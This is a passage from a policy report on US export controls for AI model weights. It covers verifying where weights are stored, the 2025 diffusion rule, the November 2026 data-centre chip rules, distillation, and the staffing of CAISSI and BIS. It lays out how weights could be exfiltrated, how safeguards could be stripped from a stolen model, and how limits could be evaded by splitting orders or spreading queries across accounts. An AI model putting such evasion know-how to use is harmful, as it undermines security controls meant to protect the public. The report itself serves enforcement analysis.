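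Giving notice also makes mistakes less likely. Anthropic was best placed to rerun Amazon's prompts on other models, and it could have done so before the shutdown if officials had sent it the prompts. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists, including people who defend the networks that officials wanted to protect, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The lack of notice also hurt customers abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without any remedy under their contracts.

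In August, in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the company's Fifth Amendment right to notice, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She also found that it had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Her ruling does not decide whether the June letter was lawful, and a court might let officials act faster if they fear an imminent attack. But it suggests that a claim of national security will not always excuse a failure to give notice.

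Officials can disclose their legal grounds and still keep a jailbreak secret. Reuters had seen a copy of the confidential June letter by Monday, and Bloomberg published it on Tuesday. The public could then read which powers Lutnick had used, but not what the government had found when it tested the model.

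## Checking that controlled weights stay where they are allowed

After ruling that a model is controlled, officials have to find out whether its weights stay with the people and in the places the licence allows. Customs records help with this for chips. Coyne reported in *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*, slides from the BIS office he directs, that China's monthly imports from Malaysia under the tariff code for GPU servers rose from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024. That code also covers other equipment, so the rise does not prove smuggling, but it gave officials a reason to look at Malaysia. The method already fails for some machines, such as cooling systems for quantum computers. Coyne could not judge the control on these, partly because they have no tariff code of their own.

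Weights have no tariff code and don't go through customs. They can be copied abroad within an hour, leaving the original in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and judged the risk for weights to be even greater. An inspector can confirm that a file is where it should be, but showing that no other copy exists is much harder.

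### Four kinds of breach

An **unlicensed transfer** may be accidental, as when a developer's backup system copies the weights to a data centre in a country that the licence does not cover. Officials can find such a copy by comparing the developer's storage records with the licence, because the developer has not tried to hide it. If the developer is hiding the transfer, officials need records that the developer does not control, such as those of the foreign data centre.

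**Unauthorised access** can happen on a permitted machine in a permitted country. The 2025 rule waived the deemed-export requirement only for "permanent regular employees" of American and favoured foreign companies, so a foreign contractor in the same office could have needed a licence to open the same file. An access log shows which account opened the file, but officials also need personnel records to find out who was using the account and on what terms that person worked there. The same applies to a customer that hosts the model on its own servers, since its staff may be able to copy the file.

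**Theft** may leave signs such as unusual network traffic or a login at a strange hour. Otherwise, the first sign may be the model turning up elsewhere. A developer can train the model in advance to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on suspicious services. This will not detect a stolen model that an intelligence agency runs only on its own closed network.

**A false statement about training** may involve no movement of the weights, in which case traffic records don't help. A developer near the threshold might understate its total training compute or leave out a teacher model. Officials have to compare the developer's account with its chip records, its cloud bills and what its staff say.

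### What each tool can prove

| Tool | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Register of copies | Where the developer says its copies are | Copies that nobody entered |
| Access logs | Which accounts opened the file, and when | Borrowed passwords; administrators who can edit the log |
| Outbound traffic limits | That the file could not have left through a given connection in a given time | Other connections; drives that someone carries out |
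| Site inspections | That the listed machines hold the listed files | Other sites; anything that happens after the visit |
| Security audits | That the safeguards worked when the auditor tested them | Earlier thefts; insiders who have permission to open the file |
| Checks on end users | Who owns the recipient and what it says it will do | Front companies; later changes of owner or use |
| Whistleblower channels | Where to look for a hidden copy or a false record | Breaches that no willing insider knows about |

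A register of copies is the starting point, because it gives inspectors a list to check and makes an omission easier to punish. Finding an unlisted copy is harder. If a developer has 2,500 servers and inspectors search 500 of them at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding a copy stored on a single server.

A copy in use is easier to find. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 35 chips, and therefore five of these servers, so the inspectors would have a 67 per cent chance of searching at least one of them. A tip from an engineer about which rack to open would improve those odds far more than a larger search. A whistleblower channel is therefore worth having, even though a tip is not proof until someone checks it. The channel should be open to contractors and foreign staff, who may run the servers that hold the extra copy.

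Inspectors also need a way to recognise controlled weights. Comparing hashes fails if someone has changed even one weight. Comparing a sample of the weights works better, because light fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. Neither method works on an encrypted model, which looks like any other encrypted file. Inspectors would have to ask the developer to decrypt it and treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion.

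Access logs are useful only if the people they cover cannot alter them. The developer can immediately send each entry to a separate system with different administrators. Someone also has to read the entries, because quietly copying one file would attract much less attention than the Hugging Face attack did.

### What the 2025 rule required of people who moved weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security described its licence policy for weights in three different ways. In one passage of its introduction, it wrote that it would presume denial for every application. On the next page, it limited this presumption to destinations outside the favoured list. Only the third version, in the regulation itself, had legal force. That text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the presumption to end users whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favoured countries.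 The Paris office of a Brazilian company would therefore face a presumption of denial, although the second version points to approval.

Many transfers would have needed no licence. Under License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), a company from a favoured country could have received controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. The building that stored the weights would have had to meet three sets of conditions.

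The first set covered general security. The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for approving unclassified cloud services, along with some extra controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.

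The second set dealt with AI systems. The company had to log how people used them and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out the rate at which each connection to the weights legitimately needed to send data, then monitor the connection and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed for this risk.

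For weights of 2.8 terabytes, the six-month test works out as follows:

2.8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 million bits a second

At four bytes a token, that is about 44,000 tokens a second. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 1,000 simultaneous users exceeds that rate, so any popular model would have needed the narrow interface. Smaller models are harder to protect this way. At one megabit a second, someone could extract the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, in less than three days.

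The third set covered staff. The company had to screen everyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based in such a country. It also needed a programme to identify insiders who might steal or misuse what they had access to.

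These were serious conditions, but BIS might not have known which buildings they applied to. For large chip orders, the exporter had to get a signed certificate from the recipient and send it to BIS. The exception didn't require such a certificate for weights, or any notice of where they had gone. Companies had to keep records of using the exception, and BIS could see the assessor's yearly certification, but officials would first have had to learn that the site existed.

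BIS planned to supervise validated end users, the data centres it approved to import chips in bulk, much more closely. According to AGORA's copy of the text, they had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years, let officials review those records on site and report any failure to meet a condition. Sites that held only weights under the exception had none of these special duties. Extending the duties to those sites would have closed much of the gap in supervision.

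Data centres that sought approval for a single country also had to explain how they would know that their chips had not left it. BIS suggested measuring ping times, the delay before a machine answers a signal from a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server. This is a good test for chips because a chip can only be in one place. If used for weights, it would show that one machine with a copy is still in the approved country, but not where any other copies are.

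### Foreign-trained weights and cloud customers

The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad. BIS did this through a foreign-direct-product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment. If a developer trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the model's weights were also subject to the EAR.

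Suppose an Indian company had trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips. India was not on the favoured list, so the company would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Singapore, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Even giving the weights to another company in India would have required a licence. A French developer in the same position could have used License Exception AIA.

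BIS had few ways to enforce this broad claim. A weights file does not record which chips produced it. BIS could have started by tracing chip sales, but the Indian company might have rented the chips, and only the company's logs or its cloud provider's would link those chips to the model. The threat would have worked mainly on companies that wanted to keep buying American chips.

Cloud providers were best placed to notice a large foreign training run, so BIS added a warning sign, or "red flag", for them. It applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or parent company was outside the favoured countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding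 a violation.

A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer does with the finished weights. If the provider asks before training, the customer can easily lie, or change its plans afterward. The provider would learn more by logging any large transfer out of the rented machines and asking the customer about it.

BIS replaced this warning in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the rule. As Mondaq describes the new policy, training a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country was a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model with such uses for one of these customers could be added to the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American technology. The new policy covered fewer customers and depended more on the model's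 purpose than on where its weights went.

### Checking a training run from chip records

An official who suspects that a developer has reported a false training total can start with the number of chips the developer has. In the earlier example, each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. 5,000 of these chips could perform at most 6.5 × 10^25 operations if they ran nonstop for 150 days. A developer with only those chips could not have passed 10^26 operations in that time.

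For a developer with 20,000 chips, the ceiling is 2.6 × 10^26, so the official has to find out what the chips were used for. Electricity records can narrow this down. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them at full power need about 14 megawatts before cooling. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such figures would reveal a large undeclared cluster, but not whether it was used to train one model or to answer questions for millions of customers.

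Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a more exact method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run each came from. They would then repeat short parts of that run to check that training led from one saved copy to the next. If it did not, the transcript would be false. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

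Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^26 run would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier, so money is not a serious obstacle. Reproducing the results exactly is more of a problem, because chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits. Inspectors have to allow for these differences without leaving room for a forgery. They would also need to handle the training data and saved copies of the weights, so they would have to work at the developer's site or somewhere equally secure.

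In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested methods for checking transcripts. The methods caught several kinds of forgery, but the tests used GPT-2 and other small language models. Checking a run spread over thousands of chips is a much larger engineering job, particularly if failed machines and restarts have left gaps in the record.

More recent work relies on evidence from the chip itself about what it has done. The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware guarantees is a design for future equipment. The enclave pilot of August 2026 used real chips, but only to test a small, finished model. Calculating a total for a training run would require signed statements from every chip in the run and a way to add them up, which the pilot did not attempt.

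For now, officials would have to rely on inventories, bills, logs and interviews. These can catch a developer that understates its total by half, but they are unlikely to settle a dispute over a gap as small as the 8 per cent in the earlier example.

### The November 2026 controls on data centres

By the time BIS removed its entry for weights, it was much more worried about Chinese companies renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that these companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, so they rented time on chips bought by data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

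Under the rule of 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows, or has reason to know, that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

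989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750, which is close enough. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The 2025 rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore keeps the number of chips that Chinese companies can rent at one data centre far below what they would need to train a leading model. It does much less to stop them from using weights they already have, because the same chips have enough memory to hold about 20 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

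BIS made suppliers responsible for much of the checking. A chip exporter must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS had already attached a similar condition to some chip sales to China itself. The Federal Register text requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

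The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Jakarta takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the centre needs a licence even though nothing has moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn recipients of this when they ship without a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said which factors it will weigh or what happens to a centre whose application is still pending at the deadline.

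Chip shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. These reports would give officials better information about where the chips are than they have about weights.

The rule concerns models in one respect. BIS also counts computing power that a data centre provides to a customer elsewhere if the centre knows the customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a model to a firm in Shanghai could create a licence requirement for the data centre's chips. The same sale would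 not trigger the rule if the developer had rented only 500 H100s or trained the model on its laptops.

One way round the limit is to split the order. BIS adds together data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", so renting 700 chips at each of five connected sites would exceed the limit. But sites that have different owners and do unrelated work may not count as linked. Using separate sites would be awkward for training one large model, which needs constant communication between chips, but workable for running five copies of a finished one.

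BIS also maintains that some of this was illegal all along. Its 2023 controls covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now reads this to include cases in which such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies in violation to report themselves. Voluntary disclosure can reveal breaches that inspectors would miss, but companies will hesitate to report conduct that many of them had thought was lawful.

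Under this rule, an American developer has to know who will use its chips in Jakarta, but no control-list entry requires it to say whether it has stored its best model there. For chips, BIS can check buyers, serial numbers and buildings. Those checks can also help with weights, because anyone who wants to run a stolen model at scale needs chips, but the current limit is too high to make that difficult.

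### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The student in the earlier example learned partly from 2 trillion tokens of answers from its 400-billion-parameter teacher. At four bytes a token, those answers take up 8 terabytes, 20 times as much as the teacher's weights at one byte each. Customers can receive all of them through ordinary use of the service, so a limit designed to protect the weights file would not stop them.

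The developer may still notice the volume. If the rival spread the 2 trillion tokens over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would receive 2 million tokens a day, which is heavy use. But copying a narrower skill can take far fewer tokens. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of several smaller published models. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, that is 4 billion tokens. Spread over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would receive 40,000 tokens a day, about what a busy programmer might use.

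A control like 4E091 could legally cover the student model. BIS counted the teacher's training compute towards the student's total, and its rule on foreign-trained weights would have covered a student trained abroad on American chips. But if the student was already in Shanghai, requiring an American licence to move it would have had little practical effect. The provision was more useful against a company in the United States or an allied country that distilled a controlled model and then wanted to send the student elsewhere.

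The November controls would not have caught the example either. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, chips totalling just under the 12 million limit could do this in about 70 days. To make such a run impractical, BIS would have to lower the limit to a small fraction of its present level, and would then need to examine many ordinary customers.

Developers are better equipped to respond than export officials are. They can limit how many queries each customer makes, look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, and withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Government could help by letting competing developers share the names of suspicious customers. Each of these measures will also mean more delays and refusals for researchers and companies with good reasons to run millions of queries.

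Distillation weakens the case for controlling weights but does not remove it. A student model learns from the answers its maker collected, and it may be poor at tasks they did not cover. It also tends to pick up the teacher's refusals along with its skills, so someone who wants help with an attack has trouble getting the right examples. A thief with the weights has the whole model and can remove the safeguards. A developer has to secure the weights to guard against theft and know its customers to guard against distillation. A developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign nationals, as Anthropic could not in June 2026, will also struggle to tell a rival laboratory's accounts from everyone else's.

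## Staff, budgets and who does what

Government staff have to carry out the tests, rulings and inspections behind an export control, though developers can watch their own customers. The United States has few people who can do this work for AI models. Its testing centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and BIS has a long queue of ordinary licence applications.

### The jobs and the skills they take

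| Job | Main work | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Test builder | Writes private tests and replaces saturated ones | Hacking, biology or chemistry, with statistics |
| Model engineer | Runs and fine-tunes models, reads the records of each run | Machine-learning engineering |
| Security officer | Protects weights, test questions and machines | Network security, counter-intelligence |
| Licensing officer | Classifies models and decides applications | Export rules, and enough engineering to read a training log |
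| Lawyer | Drafts letters and list entries, handles appeals | Export and administrative law |
| Intelligence analyst | Traces front companies and follows foreign developers | Languages, company records, classified sources |
| Inspector | Checks copies, access logs and training records | Auditing, computer forensics |

Testing a model is labour-intensive. IFP, the think tank that wants a national sprint to SL5 security, has also estimated the cost of the centre's work. It says testers have to try several set-ups to find the one that brings out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it failed or the question was faulty. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. The agent may make a serious mistake on the way to a correct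 booking, and only someone who reads every step will notice.

Building the tests costs even more. IFP proposes spending $24.6 million a year on developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million on running tests and following the field. It expects development costs to fall once the main tests exist. That may be optimistic for cyber tests, because models have been catching up with them quickly.

### CAISSI's money, directors and silence

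Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the centre's usable budget nearer $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years. The Associated Press puts the $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

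IFP assumes that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and adds about 30 per cent for contractors, computing and other costs. At those rates, $10 million would pay for 22 people and $15 million for 33. The actual headcount may differ, but the centre clearly cannot be large. The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, though they administer the whole AI Act and many are lawyers, economists and policy staff.

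The centre may get more money. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for it, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks would fund a "limited" centre able to run basic tests. IFP's "equipped" version, which could do everything required of it under the administration's AI Action Plan, would cost $84 million. A House bill to make the centre permanent would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

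The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, within days of Collin Burns's appointment, the White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting head since then.

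In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, ordered the centre to stop publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the halt was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The White House also had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued internally, and some results still came out in July. But in late November, the latest news item on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the GLM-5.2 assessment.

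This would matter a lot if BIS listed weights again, because 4E091 let exporters rely only on technical opinions the government had published. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. Budd, a Republican, argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American companies about unsafe Chinese models.

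### BIS has more people but a long queue

BIS is many times larger. Its funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and its funding roughly doubled, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO also found that BIS had not assessed how many people and what skills it would need in the long term. But in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5 per cent of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

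BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million Congress enacted for 2026, according to Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The request would bring the agency to 1,077 posts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 posts for finding leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 specialised engineers. The engineers would advise on licences and appear as expert witnesses in criminal cases. Some might be able to read a training log, but they would also have to cover every other technology on the control list. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's commentary, notes that almost none of the increase would go to licensing support.

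The delays are in licensing. In fiscal 2023 BIS handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days each. By August 2025 thousands were stuck, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). A year later the US-China Business Council surveyed 31 American firms that sell to China, and 95 per cent reported delays. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports that, according to the council's president, some cases had waited more than a year, although BIS's policies set a norm of 90 days. The survey is a poor guide to licences for, say, a server in Dublin, because the firms want quicker approvals and all sell to the most sensitive market.

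Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blames unclear policy towards China and heavy turnover. One current and two former employees told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, screens every application himself. In its defence, the Commerce Department said in 2025 that BIS would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave security questions. Closer scrutiny may well be right for advanced chips. But if one person has to see every application, hiring more licensing officers will mostly lengthen the queue for his review, and giving an answer on a model within 72 hours would need a separate process.

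The bureau's inspectors also have the wrong experience for checking model weights. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, of which BIS made 1,786 after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at American embassies did about 88 per cent of them. These officers would be useful for visiting a data centre in Jakarta, but they would need to know how to search a server. A check made after a weights file has been sent can also come too late.

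BIS would also need analysts to find out whether the control was working. Kevin Wolf, who ran its export administration under President Obama, warned in 2024 that it lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), he proposed a Commerce office to study the controls' effects and report to Congress. For weights, the office might first compare the cost of the licences with how many months they delay rivals.

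### An illustrative staffing estimate

The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the work. Suppose officials test 24 models a year and each takes 24 person-weeks, or six people for four weeks:

24 models × 24 person-weeks = 576 person-weeks

576 ÷ 46 working weeks ≈ 12.5 full-time testers

Officials might also retest each model after six months, with half the effort of the first test. That would add 288 person-weeks and raise the number of testers needed to about 19.

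If the tests are classified, the office needs even more staff, because new testers can't start that work until they have clearances. Suppose a clearance takes nine months and a tester stays for three years. Each tester is available for classified work only three-quarters of the time, so the office has to employ 25 people to have 19 available. If testers stay for only two years, it has to employ 30.

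The number of models arriving each month will vary around the average of two. If releases are independent, there is about a 5 per cent chance of five or more in a given month, and nearly an even chance of at least one such month in a year. First tests of five models would take 120 person-weeks, so finishing them in 30 days would require 28 available testers. Nineteen testers would need more than six weeks, even if they did no other work. Releases probably cluster more than this calculation assumes, because developers respond to each other's launches.

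An office with 25 testers might also need 20 test builders, 10 security officers, eight inspectors, six licensing officers, six intelligence analysts and four lawyers, for a total of 79 people. Guarding one door around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, the 79 staff would cost about $28 million a year, or $36 million with IFP's allowances for computing and other costs. A secure site with hundreds of chips would cost extra.

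The $36 million is only about a sixth of the increase BIS has requested for 2027, so Congress could find the money fairly easily. It will be harder to find 45 people who can build and run these tests.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

IFP bases its cost estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the centre needs people who could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". IFP proposes using existing special pay scales for senior scientists and team leaders. Neither approach will match the companies' offers, though some people will accept less for a few years of unusual work.

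Short tours are hard to combine with security clearances, as the two-year case in the estimate shows. The government normally grants clearances only to American citizens, which rules out many of the developers' foreign researchers. It could reduce both problems by keeping most tests unclassified and reserving cleared staff for the classified ones.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people with the most experience of frontier models have usually worked for a company that makes them. A tester who still owns shares in Anthropic should not decide whether Anthropic needs a licence. But the White House removed Burns for having worked there at all, which some officials attribute to the administration's feud with the company. Excluding all former employees would rule out much of the field. It would be more sensible to make recruits sell their shares and to bar them from working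 on their former employer's models for a year or two.

When staff leave, the office loses what it spent on hiring them. CISA, one of the agencies running the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, has also lost staff. It went from about 3,300 people in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The Homeland Security secretary now wants to recruit roughly 600 people, but the administration has proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts in its 2027 budget, which could make specialists with other offers hesitate to join.

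The centre can host guest researchers as well as hire federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and other agencies can lend it staff or pay it to run tests for them. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and thinks they would not sustain even the limited version. It also supports a bill to create a NIST foundation, a non-profit that could fund fellowships with money from industry and charities. If developers paid for the fellows, the conflict of interest would return in another form.

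The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors can usually pay more than a federal agency. Private evaluators such as METR have more experience with the newest models, but they currently depend on the developers, who can limit their access or stop working with them. If BIS hired the evaluators and required developers to give them access, that dependence would largely end. The government would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad report.

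### Letting a language model do the classifying

Software might take over some of the routine work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few product descriptions and pictures and asked for the products' control-list codes. The model's only tool let it look up federal regulations. According to the institute's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the model recognised an Nvidia Vera Rubin board from a photograph alone. It also classified an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine from its mistyped name, and it combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations.

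These results are promising but do not establish an accuracy rate. In one case the model noticed that the figures in the description were the ones used in a particular entry. A real data sheet full of irrelevant numbers might not give that hint. The institute recommends a BIS pilot with realistic documents and unusual items. It argues that automation saves labour only if the model is at least as reliable as the officer, because an officer who checks a classification properly has to repeat the work. By the method used earlier for the network tests, a model would need 368 correct answers in a row to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 1 per cent.

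The named examples are hardware, and classifying weights is a different task. A language model could calculate training compute from a developer's report and flag a missing teacher model, but it could not determine from documents whether the weights could be used to break into a network. Choosing the software would also be awkward because the best tools come from the companies under review. BIS could hardly use an Anthropic model to rule on OpenAI's weights, or on Anthropic's. For now, automation would help most by reducing licensing officers' work on ordinary products, but the gain would be small if every application still had to wait for the under secretary.

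### Four possible homes

| Home | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (CAISSI and BIS) | Model testing and export law | Adequate for most tests | Weak at present | Fast for letters, slow for licences |
| Intelligence agencies | Strong on hacking and foreign threats | Strong | Weak, with little outside review | Fast within one agency |
| Energy Department laboratories | Strong on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers; large computers | Strong | Moderate | Slower, since BIS must act on their findings |
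| Independent body | Depends on whom it can hire | Would have to build it | Potentially the strongest | Slow to create |

**Commerce** already has both the testers and the power to require a licence, so it can send a letter within a day of a finding. CAISI can also test quickly: it finished its work on GLM-5.2 in 22 days, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the remaining nine days before release were not spent on testing. But its official mission covers unclassified evaluations, so it must rely on other agencies for classified ones. The department also promotes American exports, and its management is in dispute. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that some former officials describe "chaos" and allege failures to act on evidence of smuggling.

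In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce. By November the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press.

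Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Staff could also interfere to hurt a company the president dislikes. An informal arrangement makes either kind of interference hard to trace, because there may be no written instruction for a court or a congressional committee to demand.

Others think that closeness to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a testing centre is of little use if nobody consults it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its July programme for coordinating reports of software flaws. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre could use more resources, but its budget is still $10 million. The centre could brief the White House daily and still send its signed findings to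 BIS and Congress at the same time, which would give it influence without letting anyone quietly change a result.

**The intelligence agencies** have the strongest case for testing cyber capabilities, where the NSA already decides which models are covered. They know what foreign services are looking for, and they have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They are less suited to judging biological risks or explaining a decision to an exporter. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may also want to keep a flaw secret when a model finds one during a test, even if the developer and the public would be better off knowing about it.

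A tester inside a security department can lose its independence quickly. The Pentagon has an office that tests new weapons and reports to Congress on whether they work. After a memo from the defence secretary in May 2025, the office lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). It has since put its public reports behind a login for Defense Department cardholders, although the law requires it to publish them. An official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports, an argument that would also apply to almost any report on a dangerous model.

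**The Energy Department's laboratories** know more than Commerce or the NSA about nuclear weapons and have long worked on chemical and biological threats. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in these fields with the Energy or Homeland Security departments anyway. Contractors run most of the laboratories, which gives their scientists some independence from political leaders, but the department pays for the work and can stop it. The laboratories do not license exports, so their findings would have to go through the department to BIS, which already consults the department on licence applications.

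**An independent body** could take two forms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-led body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Fees from developers could pay for market salaries, which would solve the worst hiring problem. But companies that wanted a lenient ruling would be paying the examiners, and because there are so few frontier developers, each would have much more influence than a single broker has over FINRA. Congress could instead create a public agency with fixed terms for its leaders and a levy that companies cannot withhold. That would probably be the most independent option, but it would need a new law, a secure building and staff recruited from the same small pool of candidates.

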